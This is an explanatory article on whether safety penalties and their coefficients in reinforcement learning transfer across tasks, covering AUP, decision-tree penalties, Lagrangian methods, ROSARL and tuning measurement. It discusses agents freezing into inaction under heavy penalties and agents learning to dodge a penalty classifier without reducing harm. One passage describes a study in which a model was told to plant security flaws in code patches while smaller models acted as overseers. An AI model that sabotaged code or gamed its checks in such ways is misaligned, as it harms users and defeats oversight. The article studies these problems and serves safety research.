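If the test had covered only levels without spawners, a reader comparing damage alone would have preferred the simple penalty. AUP's advantage is that one set of settings kept the agents working on all four tasks. With the simple penalty, one set of settings produced careful agents on some tasks and useless ones on others, the same pattern as in the three rooms.

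Another control calculated the auxiliary reward without an encoder, as a random weighted sum of the picture's pixels. On the tuning task in the June version, this did better than PPO and worse than AUP. The auxiliary reward can therefore be quite arbitrary, but some choices work better than others.

### More levels

Eight levels are few enough for an agent to memorise, as the Procgen experiments showed. On the tuning task, Turner and colleagues also trained agents on 16 levels, on 32, and on a new level in every episode. The last condition is the closest the study comes to testing on held-out levels, because the agent can't rely on having seen a level before.

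As the number of levels grew, agents tended to earn less reward and do more damage. But even the worst AUP configuration did far less damage than PPO at every number of levels. With a new level every episode, AUP could reduce damage substantially without losing reward.

However, the version that Turner and colleagues single out for this success used an encoder that produces 16 numbers per picture, instead of their default of one. On eight levels, a single number had worked best. The best encoder size may therefore depend on how varied the levels are. If so, it is another setting that a designer would have to choose again. Turner's first SafeLife post, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, had also used 16 numbers. It reported that agents completed most levels flawlessly, with "some generalization issues" that Turner attributed to the learning algorithm rather than to AUP.

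The paper also attributes the problem to the learning algorithm, since PPO on its own did worse with more levels. One NeurIPS referee was not convinced, because PPO's own reward and damage had changed little. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to reuse the penalty, because a better learning algorithm would fix the problem without changes to the penalty if PPO is the cause. A better algorithm won't help if the penalty itself is the cause, for example because one number can't summarise many different levels.

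### Heavier penalties

The study also tested final λ values of 0.5, 1 and 5 on the tuning task. At 0.5 the agents became more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving. A referee was puzzled that damage did not fall steadily as λ rose, and asked for the results to be checked.

An agent that stands still never incurs a penalty under AUP, because the penalty for doing nothing is zero by definition. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties that a program can verify, reports a similar collapse into inaction, which it calls the "inaction trap". When the training reward consisted of the penalty alone, task success fell to zero on every seed. The paper recommends letting the outcome reward drive learning and using the penalty only to steer it.

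The sweep locates the upper limit of λ only roughly, since it jumps from the default to 0.5. It also covers only append-still-easy, so nobody knows how close the default came to the limits on the other three tasks. Perhaps a wide range of values would have worked on all of them, which would make the penalty easy to reuse. Or the default may have been barely adequate on prune-still-easy, and a larger value might have removed more than a quarter of the damage. Running the same sweep on every task, once the main results were final, would have settled this.

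### What the referees asked

In the most detailed NeurIPS review, the referee marked as crucial the question of whether the agents were evaluated on held-out levels or on the levels they had trained on. The referee said either would be fine as long as the paper specified which. The final text specifies the training levels.

Memorisation weakens a claim about tuned-reward transfer less than it might seem to, because an agent that has memorised eight levels can still show which behaviour the reward favours in them. But the main results are no evidence for policy transfer, because the agent may have memorised a safe route through each level without learning to recognise what is fragile.

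The referee also asked how Turner and colleagues had chosen their settings, and suggested that the results would be stronger if they had used only one of the four tasks to choose them. In the June version, they said only that most settings matched SafeLife's defaults. In the final text, they say that they tuned only on append-still-easy. Without that statement, readers could not rule out that the settings were a compromise chosen after looking at all four tasks, as in the study by Miret and colleagues.

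The defaults reflect some outside information, since SafeLife's designers had already trained agents on several kinds of level. But they are settings for the learning algorithm, such as the size of its updates, and were also available for PPO. They did not include λ for AUP.

The same referee's third question is hard to answer. How should designers decide when to stop training, or which of several agents to keep, if they can't measure the true side effects? The referee wondered whether the penalty itself could serve as the measure. The example of the vase on the conveyor belt shows why that is risky.

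### Which kind of transfer this is

The study is evidence that a penalty tuned on one task can transfer to other tasks in the same game. The same λ and recipe reduced damage on three tasks that weren't used to choose them. However, prune-still-easy was the only one of the three where the agents both trained from scratch for the standard number of steps and kept up with PPO's reward, and it showed the smallest improvement. The referee who asked about held-out levels called the work a proof of concept that AUP can scale up, not a thorough evaluation, and considered that a significant contribution in itself.

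The formula and λ stayed fixed, but the reward still differed between runs because each run trained its own encoder. Turner and colleagues note that the resulting auxiliary rewards aren't comparable between trials. The 2019 AUP formula divided the penalty by a scale to remove such differences, but the 2020 formula does not. If one encoder produces numbers twice as large as another for the same pictures, the same λ penalises the same broken pattern twice as heavily. The settings worked despite this, which suggests that λ doesn't have to be exact, at least on these tasks.

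Miret and colleagues trained their reusable safe agent on SafeLife's own step-by-step measure of side effects, which AUP never uses. AUP therefore needs less from the designers of a new environment, but it must train there for 1.1 million steps to learn what to penalise.

Only the method transferred from gridworlds to SafeLife. The values of λ and the discount factor changed, as did the number of auxiliary rewards and how they were generated. Unexpectedly, the far larger SafeLife levels needed only one auxiliary reward, fewer than the small crate board. Turner had no explanation for this, and until someone finds one, the number needed in a third environment has to be found by tuning there.

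Some environments may not allow the recipe. A referee pointed out that realistic settings may have no obvious way of "doing nothing", which the penalty needs for its comparison, and that a long period of random exploration may be impractical. A household robot that took 100,000 random actions to train its encoder would probably break the vases before the penalty was in place. In 2021, Turner added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* the concern that the penalty may miss harm far away from the agent. An agent that physically handles objects tends to lose some of its own options when it breaks them, but distant harm may leave its options untouched, so the penalty would stay near zero whatever the value of λ.

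## The same method set up afresh in unrelated domains

When Turner and colleagues moved AUP from gridworlds to SafeLife, they had to choose most of its settings again. Carmel and Katz designed their method to be set up again in each domain, using examples of bad behaviour there to build a new penalty.

### From labelled mistakes to a penalty

The recipe starts with an agent that has already trained on its task reward and does something its designers dislike.

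1. **Label.** A person looks through records of the agent's behaviour and marks pairs of state and action as desirable or undesirable.
2. **Fit a tree.** A *decision tree*, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, learns to predict the labels. It can then judge pairs that nobody has labelled.
3. **Inspect.** The designers read the tree and correct it if the labels were wrong or missed relevant cases.
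4. **Retrain.** The agent trains again. Whenever the tree flags an action, the training program multiplies a positive reward by a modifier α between 0 and 1, or divides a negative reward by α.
5. **Sweep.** The designers train agents with several values of α and keep the value that gives the best reward.

With α = 0.5, a reward of 10 becomes 5 and a reward of −4 becomes −8. Like λ, the modifier sets the strength of the penalty, but lower values mean heavier penalties. Because the penalty is proportional to the reward, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the balance between them, whereas with a fixed λ it would.

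The sign of the reward matters instead. At α = 0.1, a flagged action loses 0.9 points if its reward was 1, 9 points if its reward was −1, and nothing if its reward was 0. Adding a constant to every reward would therefore change the penalty, even in a game of fixed length, where the constant makes no difference to the task. Carmel and Katz call their formula quite arbitrary and note that designers could use another.

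### Three domains

The network controller, Aurora, decides how fast a computer sends data, based on the last ten time steps. Carmel and Katz penalised it for slowing down when the network was almost free of delays and losses. The traffic controller sees which of 80 road segments contain cars and picks one of four light patterns. Its bad behaviour was to give a green light to empty lanes while other lanes were jammed. In Snake, the bad behaviour was to turn away from an apple the snake was heading for when no obstacle was nearby.

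| | Network | Traffic lights | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs, bad / good | 11,000 / 11,000 | 14,000 / 82,000 | 3,500 / 18,000 |
| Values of α | 9, from 1 to 0.01 | 5, from 1 to 0.1 | 5, from 1 to 0.1 |
| Agents per value | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in bad behaviour | About 60% | 89.4% | 93% |
| Task reward | Generally rose | Rose | Fell by about 1.5% |
| Extra training time | Up to 38% | About 11% | About 1% |

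Bad behaviour fell as penalties rose in all three domains, and reward fell only in Snake. This is a much better outcome than in HASARD, where too high a penalty coefficient made the agent stop working on the task. The difference is probably because the flagged actions were mistakes at the task itself. A junction that gives a green light to an empty lane moves fewer cars, so an agent that stops doing this also earns more reward. By contrast, a robot that drives round a vase arrives later. We therefore learn little from these three domains about how high a penalty can go, which matters most when safety and the task conflict.

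A comparison with VIPER, which copies a trained agent's behaviour into a decision tree without using labels of bad behaviour, supports the same conclusion. At the road junction, VIPER's copy behaved badly much less often than the original agent and earned about as much reward as the penalised one. The penalised agent still had the lowest rate of bad behaviour, but some of the improvement was possible without a penalty.

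The rule for choosing α also has a gap, because it is based only on reward, and the penalty lowered reward in Snake. Unless some mild value of α earned more reward than no penalty, the rule would pick α = 1, which leaves the original agent unchanged.

### What moved between the domains

| Carried over | Rebuilt in each domain |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps | The definition of bad behaviour, and the labels |
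| The use of a decision tree | The questions the tree may ask, and the fitted tree |
| The formula that scales the reward | The value of α |

The sweeps of α overlap at 0.5 and 0.1, and the trends suggest that 0.1 might have worked in all three domains. A value of 0.1 would be reasonable to fix in advance for a fourth domain.

Carmel and Katz changed one component between domains, the *grammar*, which is their term for the set of tests that a tree may use. For the network, the tests concern recent values, their differences and their averages. The traffic grammar adapts these tests to single lanes. The Snake grammar instead compares directions, for example whether the apple is in the direction the snake is facing.

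With the Snake grammar, the tree for the road junction needed 20 layers of questions instead of 10. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on good actions and on bad ones, was 98%, compared with over 99% for the original tree. The traffic grammar also produced a deeper and less accurate tree for Snake. That tree's first question was whether the average of two entries, "apple above" and "apple to the right", was zero.

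The experiment measured how easy the trees were to read, and the swapped trees were harder to read. It did not include retraining agents with them. A 98% accurate tree might still make a good penalty, or its extra errors might occur in the situations that matter most.

### Scoring the outcome

Carmel and Katz measured the share of undesirable actions before and after retraining, but do not say whether they identified those actions by the criteria behind the labels or by the tree. If they used the tree, the result shows only that agents learned to avoid the actions the tree flags.

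The difference would have been small for the original agents, since each tree reproduced more than 99% of the labels. Retraining could widen the difference because it rewards the agent for finding bad actions that the tree misses. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bad actions, of which the tree flags 990 and misses 10. After retraining, the agent takes 270, of which the tree flags 70 and misses 200. The number of flagged actions would fall by 93%, but the number of bad actions would fall by only 73%.

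Scoring by the labelling criteria would avoid this error, but it would still test only the behaviour the designers had in mind. Carmel and Katz mention another known fault in Aurora, which sometimes sends faster into an already congested network. A penalty on slowing down might make that fault more common. The higher rewards are some evidence that it did not, because Aurora loses reward for delays and lost data. A direct count of both faults would be better evidence.

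The labels in the experiments were also easier to learn than those the method is meant for, because they followed explicit criteria. The method is intended for cases where people recognise bad behaviour but can't write a rule for it. For Aurora, one criterion was that all ten recent values of a measure of lost data lay below 1.2, and the tree learned thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2. Labels based on human judgement would probably contain more disagreements, and the study doesn't show how well the method handles them.

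### Lagrangian multipliers: a limit in place of a coefficient

Carmel and Katz searched for α again in every domain. Other methods carry a rule that sets the strength of the penalty during training. The most common comes from *constrained reinforcement learning*, where designers give the agent a reward to maximise and a separate cost that measures damage, with a limit d on the average cost per episode. The coefficient λ, here called a *Lagrange multiplier*, changes after each round of training:

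new λ = max(0, λ + K × (J − d))

J is the average cost in the latest episodes and K is a step size. Suppose d is 25 and K is 0.01. If the agent's average cost is 75 units of damage, λ rises by 0.5. If it is 15, λ falls by 0.1. The self-adjusting agents in Safety Gym, HASARD and CRAX work this way, and *SGPC* (2026) still treats the method as a standard component.

A limit is easier to reuse in a new domain than λ, because "at most 25 collisions" means the same whatever the scale of the task reward. The step size, K, is harder to reuse because, like λ, it depends on the units of reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that if all rewards are ten times as large, K must be too for training to proceed as before. They proposed rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. With this change,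 training on one Safety Gym task went almost identically when rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

Under certain assumptions, the rule converges to the best policy that respects the limit. The proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may exceed the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect. λ also tends to overshoot, because it keeps rising for as long as damage is above the limit. By the time damage has come down, λ is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. λ then falls, and damage rises again.

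Stooke and colleagues reduced these swings by making λ respond to the current excess as well as to the accumulated one. A further term responds when damage is rising, before it reaches the limit. In four Safety Gym tasks, adding the term for the current excess reduced total violations over a wide range of step sizes. However, the full version has three step sizes to set instead of the original's one.

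Results elsewhere are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this version and a simpler Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning, and no Lagrangian method converged on the Reacher task. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with several types of robot, Lagrangian methods were the safest group overall but struggled to learn the task with robot arms. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more general rule that reduces the swings further, but tests it only in simulation.

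The most systematic check comes from Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on eight robot tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each, to map the best available trade-offs between reward and damage. They then ran the original update rule and the version by Stooke and colleagues at two damage limits per task. The best λ differed greatly between tasks, which is a good reason to transfer an update rule between tasks instead of a fixed λ. But neither rule was consistently better, and which did better depended on the damage limit, so a paper that tests only one limit could find either rule better.

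The limit also shares some of λ's difficulty. If every route through a room breaks something, as in one of the three rooms in the theory section, a limit of zero still makes the agent give up.

### ROSARL: a penalty computed from the environment

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, asked how large a penalty must be to guarantee the safest possible behaviour, whatever the task rewards are. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and they call a policy safe if it makes the chance of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be just below

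min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the *diameter*, is the longest average time any policy would take to finish from the worst starting point. C, the *controllability*, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions always have their intended effect and shrinks towards 0 as outcomes become more random.

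Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step, earns 1 for reaching the goal, and could take up to 20 steps. If the environment is deterministic, the formula gives a penalty of (−0.1 − 1) × 20 = −22. If slippery ground halves C, the penalty becomes −44. A larger or more slippery world needs a heavier penalty, and multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the penalty by ten.

Any heavier penalty is also safe by this definition, and its only drawback is slower learning. The theorem assumes that an agent that never finishes has an infinitely bad return, so doing nothing is never attractive. This is why the household robot that stayed on its charger at λ = 100 doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem also gives safety absolute priority, so it doesn't allow a small risk in exchange for a large gain.

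Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any milder penalty leads to unsafe behaviour for all task rewards, which can't be right in general. If the goal is one step away and the hazard is two steps away, an agent that loses a point per step prefers the goal even without a special penalty. The formula gives a heavy enough penalty, but it may be far heavier than a particular task needs.

D and C are usually unknown, so a practical version estimates the penalty during training. The agent tracks the highest and lowest returns it has predicted from any state, and the training program replaces the reward for an unsafe state with the lowest minus the highest. If the predictions have ranged from −3 to 1, the reward for an unsafe state is −4. This shortcut sets C to 1. In a more random environment, accidents lower the predictions, which increases the penalty. The theorem covers only the exact formula,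 so it does not guarantee that the estimated penalty will be large enough.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the estimate in a small lava world where a quarter of the agent's moves are random, and in two Safety Gym environments, which they changed so that any collision ends the episode. In Safety Gym, it gave safer behaviour than a standard algorithm, a Lagrangian one and another method for constrained learning. Ending the episode at a collision suits their theory, while the Lagrangian method was designed for costs that add up over an episode. In a 2024 poster, also called *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues varied the noise in Safety Gym, and the agent learned a short or long route depending on how noisy its movements were.

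Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, emphasise that the method adds no settings that need tuning. This is the method's main attraction for a claim about method transfer. The three original domains are more alike than a road junction and Snake are, but the same rule determined the penalty in all three without a search.

A formula for the penalty doesn't always remove the need for tuning. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, also derived a condition on the penalty that guarantees safety under certain assumptions. Their program solves for a λ that meets the condition by a margin Δ, but they tuned Δ separately for each of seven robot tasks. A smaller margin helped a two-legged walker, while a four-legged robot called Ant needed a larger one, so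 a designer with a new robot would not know whether to raise or lower it.

### Calibrating AUP while the agent works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for language-model agents. Their method leaves the agent's training alone and intervenes when it chooses an action, so it isn't a change to the training reward. It is relevant here because it keeps AUP's form of penalty and replaces the fixed λ with a rule. Each round goes as follows:

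1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each one a utility. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. A group of *overseers*, which may be smaller models, score every action.
3. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between its score and the fallback's score.
4. The program picks the action with the highest value of utility − λ × penalty.
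5. It observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and sets λ to λ + η × (loss − α). Here α is the failure rate that the user will tolerate and η is a step size.

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one failure, so the rule pushes the failure rate towards one in 20 actions.

The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a branch of statistics that controls error rates without assumptions about where the data come from. Overman and Bayati proved that after n rounds, the average loss is at most

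α + ((λ\* − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ\* is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the fallback. If λ\* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the bound after 300 rounds in this example is 8.7%. It holds even if an adversary picks the situations. A new λ affects the very next choice, whereas a Lagrangian rule has to wait for the policy to learn. The proof assumes that the fallback never causes harm, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that the program sees the true loss after each action. Versions with delayed or noisy reports have weaker bounds.

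In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers had told the model to plant. The least thorough served as the fallback. Ten instances of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers.

The last column of the table uses the published results to make a comparison with a hypothetical program that ignores the overseers. This program chooses at random between the fallback and the most thorough patch, in the proportion that gives the same share of flawed patches.

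| Target α | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by the random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The failure rates follow the targets closely, but they would do so even with useless overseers, because λ would rise until the agent used the fallback often enough. The overseers' contribution is the extra issues solved at a given failure rate, which here is at most about four in 300. Overman and Bayati made a different comparison, with a majority vote of the overseers whose threshold also adjusts itself. The two did about equally well until the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80%. The vote then let through far more than its target, while their method stayed within about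 two percentage points of its target.

They also tested the method on text adventure games, with five overseers that detect harm, dishonesty and similar faults. In one game with a 10% target, the violation rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the reward fell from 54 to 49. A random mix would have earned roughly 45, so the overseers may have helped more here, although the rewards varied a lot between runs.

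Between the two domains, the researchers replaced the overseers, the fallback and the definition of loss, and changed η from 0.3 to 0.1. The loss is the hardest part to supply. In the software test, they knew which patches were flawed because they had requested the flaws, but the owner of a real code base may not discover a flaw for months. The guarantee also concerns an average, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

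### Can a method with enough free choices fail?

The method "think hard and design a good penalty" would transfer to every domain where a good penalty exists. Its success would not be evidence of generalisation, because it would depend entirely on choices the method doesn't specify. The same doubt applies in some degree to every method in this section.

| Method | What the designer still supplies in a new domain |
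|---|---|
| Labels and a decision tree | Labelled examples, a grammar, α |
| Lagrangian multiplier | A cost for every kind of damage, a limit, one or more step sizes |
| ROSARL | A way to recognise unsafe states |
| Honari and colleagues' method | A way to recognise unsafe states, the margin Δ, an estimate of how soon harm follows a fatal mistake |
| Calibrated AUP | A harmless fallback, overseers, a report of every loss, α, η |

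Trying several penalty settings can produce an apparent success by luck. If a useless penalty had a 10% chance of looking good at each setting, and the settings were independent, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 41% with five settings and 61% with nine. Luck is a poor explanation for Carmel and Katz's results, however, because they averaged several agents at each setting, bad behaviour fell by a large amount, and the trend was in the same direction in three domains.

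Human judgement is a more serious concern, because Carmel and Katz chose the domains, the faults and the grammars. All three faults are also visible in a single pair of state and action, but many harms are not. A cleaning robot may do damage through a long series of actions that each look harmless, and a tree that judges one action at a time would flag none of them. Carmel and Katz list whole sequences of behaviour as future work. The three successes show that the method can work outside its original domain, but not how often it would work in domains that other people picked.

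All engineering needs some local set-up, so defenders of these methods can fairly say that needing it is not a flaw. A better test is whether the designer has the information that the set-up requires. A road engineer can label bad light changes after watching a junction for an afternoon. But if a designer chooses a penalty by counting the damage it failed to prevent, the damage has to happen first, even in a dangerous domain. ROSARL still requires a lot by this standard, because its agents learn the size of the penalty by training in places where they can enter unsafe states.

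A fair test would settle the open choices before anyone sees results from the new domain. For the recipe of Carmel and Katz, someone outside the team could pick a fourth system, such as a controller for lifts, and write down the fault and a hidden safety score. The team would then commit to the following:

- a number of labels, and who provides them;
- a procedure for choosing the grammar;
- α = 0.1, or a short list of values with a rule for choosing among them;
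- the number of seeds;
- the smallest fall in the fault, and the largest loss of reward, that would count as success.

If people who had not seen the tree gave the retrained agent's behaviour new labels, those labels would show whether the agent had only learned to avoid the tree's questions. A rival method should get the same number of labels and training runs, and the team could measure how much each method depends on separate tuning. The team would also have to publish the result for every system it was given, including those where the recipe failed.

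## Measuring and reporting the effort spent on tuning

Tuning λ can hide how fragile a penalty is. In the three rooms of the theory section, a sweep over four values found a λ that worked for each room, so a designer who tuned every room separately could report three passes out of three. But no single value worked in more than two rooms. A paper that reports only the best result for each room leaves out how well a single value did across rooms, which anyone reusing a λ in a fourth room needs to know.

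The same problem affects all *hyperparameters*, the numbers that designers set before training, such as λ, the discount factor or the size of each update. Two methods from 2024 measure how much a result depends on separate tuning. Their developers tested them only on task performance, but designers can also apply them to a safety penalty.

### Simulated papers and a shared setting

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often separate tuning leads to a wrong conclusion. They ran four learning algorithms in six small environments, 250 times for every combination of settings, which gave them a reliable ranking of the algorithms in each environment. They then simulated 10,000 papers, each using only a few of those runs per combination. The table shows the share of simulated papers that ranked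 the algorithms wrongly.

| Environment | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Even with thirty runs per setting, which is far more than is feasible for most studies of safety penalties, the ranking on Acrobot was still wrong 22% of the time.

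This happens because runs with identical settings can end very differently. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, about 70% of one algorithm's runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250. Three runs would all score around 20 about a third of the time, and a good combination of settings with that bad luck would rank below a worse one. Each algorithm had 48 or 72 combinations, so there were many chances for a mediocre one to score well by luck.

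Patterson and colleagues' alternative, the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark, has four steps:

1. **Sweep.** Run every setting in every environment a few times.
2. **Normalise.** Put the scores on a common scale. A result that beats 80% of all the results recorded in that environment becomes 0.8.
3. **Select.** Choose the one setting with the highest average over all environments.
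4. **Re-evaluate.** Run that setting many more times in each environment, and report these new results.

With only three runs per setting in the sweep, the overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. The procedure took about 1,760 hours of processor time, including 250 runs per environment in the last step. Separate tuning with ten runs per setting took about 2,210 hours and was often wrong. The benchmark is more reliable partly because it averages over six environments, so it is less reliable for identifying the best algorithm in any one of them.

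Using one setting for every environment also exposed failures that separate tuning had hidden. The DeepQ algorithm looked dependable in all six environments when tuned for each. When the same setting was used in all six, the setting with the highest average did worse than random behaviour in Cliff World and Lunar Lander. A penalty chosen by its average could likewise do well in most houses and fail disastrously in one, so readers need the result for each environment as well as the average.

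The benchmark uses all six environments to choose its setting, which makes it more lenient than a test of tuned-reward transfer. Patterson and colleagues therefore also simulated papers that tuned on two randomly chosen environments and tested on all six. Even with 100 runs per setting, the ranking of the algorithms changed greatly with the choice of tuning environments. AUP's main SafeLife test used one of four tasks for tuning, so its outcome may also have depended on the choice of task. Repeating the test while tuning on each task in turn would show how much that choice matters.

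### Putting a number on sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference between separate and shared tuning as one number:

sensitivity = (mean of the best score in each environment) − (best mean score of any single setting)

Suppose a designer tries three values of λ in two environments, with scores from 0 to 1.

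| λ | Environment A | Environment B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Tuning λ separately for each environment gives 0.9 in both. The best single value, λ = 1, gives a mean of 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

Even 0.65 is too optimistic a forecast for a new environment, because the designer found λ = 1 by looking at both A and B. A designer who had tuned on A alone would have chosen 0.1 and scored 0.3 in B. Tuning on B alone would have led to λ = 10 and a score of 0.2 in A. The same six results therefore support three very different headlines:

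| How the designer chooses λ | Mean score | What the score is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Separately in each environment | 0.9 | Method transfer |
| One value, with both environments in view | 0.65 | Whether one λ can serve both |
| In one environment, for use in the other | 0.25 | Tuned-reward transfer |

(The last score equals the sensitivity only by coincidence.)

Sensitivity means little without the scores themselves, since a useless penalty that scores 0.2 everywhere has a sensitivity of zero. It also depends on the values of λ tried. A designer who tested only λ = 1 would report zero, while one who added λ = 3 and found that it scored 0.8 in both environments would report 0.1. Adkins and colleagues warn that the choice of environments matters too, since adding easy ones can make an algorithm look less sensitive. If every λ scored 0.9 in two extra environments, the sensitivity in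 the example would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 with no change to the penalty.

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO, the algorithm used in most of the SafeLife experiments. They compared the plain version with six variants that each rescale one of its internal quantities, which many researchers expect to make tuning easier. They ran each version 200 times with each of 625 combinations of settings on each of five simulated robots. This came to more than 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of computing on a single graphics processor.

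Only three variants raised the tuned score, and all three also raised the sensitivity. In two of them, the sensitivity rose by more than the score. The best score from a single setting is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so by these estimates it fell for those two variants. With separate tuning, a paper would have reported them as improvements, although plain PPO would have been better for someone who needed one setting for all five robots.

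The five robots are fairly similar, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other environments. But the mechanism could easily apply to safety penalties, because every new penalty adds at least one setting to tune.

A second measure, *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*, counts how many settings a designer must tune separately for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. This matters for AUP because its settings include the discount factor, the number of auxiliary rewards and the encoder size as well as λ. With one seed per configuration, testing five values takes five training runs if only λ needs retuning in a new environment, but testing every combination of five values per setting takes 125 if three settings do.

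### Combining task performance and safety

Both measures need one score per run, whereas a safety penalty has at least two results, task performance and damage. Designers have to say how they combine them before they can say which λ is best. Suppose three values of λ give these results in one environment, where a safety score of 1 means no damage:

| λ | Task | Safety | Equal weights | 80% weight on safety | 80% weight on task |
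|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.42 | **0.78** |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | **0.82** | 0.28 |

The best-scoring λ changes with each choice of weights, and with 80% of the weight on safety, it produces an agent that barely attempts the task. A designer who chose the weights after seeing the results could make almost any λ look best, so the weights have to be public and fixed in advance. Alternatively, designers can set a limit on damage and compare task performance only among the values of λ that stay within it. Those who want neither rule can calculate sensitivity separately for task performance and for damage.

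Normalisation also needs care because it can remove the absolute level of damage. Adkins and colleagues rescale scores in each environment so that the 5th percentile of results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. This is reasonable for game points, but if the most careful robots in a study broke 40 vases a day and the clumsiest broke 100, the careful ones would score about 1. Counts of broken vases avoid this problem, and a limit such as "at most one a month" means the same in every house.

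### Selection leakage

When designers use the hidden safety score to choose a penalty coefficient, that score influences the result even though the agents never receive it. This is *selection leakage*. It occurred when Krakovna and colleagues chose β for relative reachability, and when SafeLife's designers suggested λ = 1.0 based on their benchmark levels.

Part of the resulting advantage is luck, since the setting with the best of several noisy scores has usually scored better than its true average. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) reports a large effect on Acrobot, where lower scores are better. One automatic search found settings that averaged 71 on the seeds used for tuning and 341 on new ones. Tuning each setting on five seeds instead of one did not help, as the averages were then 79 on the tuning seeds and 465 on new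 ones. A random search with three seeds did much better on new seeds, averaging 99 there and 88 on the tuning seeds. Designers can detect this luck by testing the chosen setting on new seeds.

Fresh seeds don't remove the rest of the advantage, which comes from information that a real designer wouldn't have. Suppose a designer tries eight coefficients, and the agent completes the task equally well at five of them, but only two of those five prevent the damage. A designer who can see the hidden score picks a safe one every time, while one who can see only task performance has to guess among the five and picks a safe one 40% of the time. A paper that selects coefficients by the hidden score would report the first designer's result, but anyone who used the penalty in a new domain would be in the second designer's position.

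Designers can choose λ in other ways, all of which have a cost:

| Basis for choosing λ | Cost |
|---|---|
| Highest task reward | Favours no penalty at all whenever safety lowers the reward, as in the rule of Carmel and Katz |
| Heaviest penalty that preserves most of the task reward | Rejects safe behaviour that takes much more time or effort |
| Lowest total penalty | Rewards agents that reduce the penalty without reducing the damage |
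| People or models that judge recordings | Takes time, and misses harm that the recordings don't show |
| Hidden score in separate tuning environments | Someone must write that score, and the chosen λ may not suit other environments |
| A value fixed in advance | May be far too high or too low |

Krakovna and colleagues adopted the second rule in 2020. Its result depends heavily on what counts as "most", as the household robot shows. Before any penalty, the robot earns 44 points by driving through the vase and 42 by taking the detour. If the designer insists on the full 44, the rule gives a λ below 2 and the robot breaks the vase. If 90% is enough, the rule gives a much larger λ and the robot takes the detour. In room B of the theory section, however, the clean route earns only a quarter as much as the route that breaks the object, so the object would break even under the 90% rule.

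*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives some idea of what designers lose without the hidden score. It compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, receives feedback on how an agent trained on it behaves, and revises it. "Supervised" methods use the benchmark's score to choose between rewards. "Unsupervised" methods never receive the score and may instead use a model that judges images of the agent. The researchers built one method of each kind, identical except for the signal that ranks the candidates. Across 21 robot tasks, the supervised version came first and the unsupervised one second, so the score helped, but the unsupervised version still beat published methods that used it.

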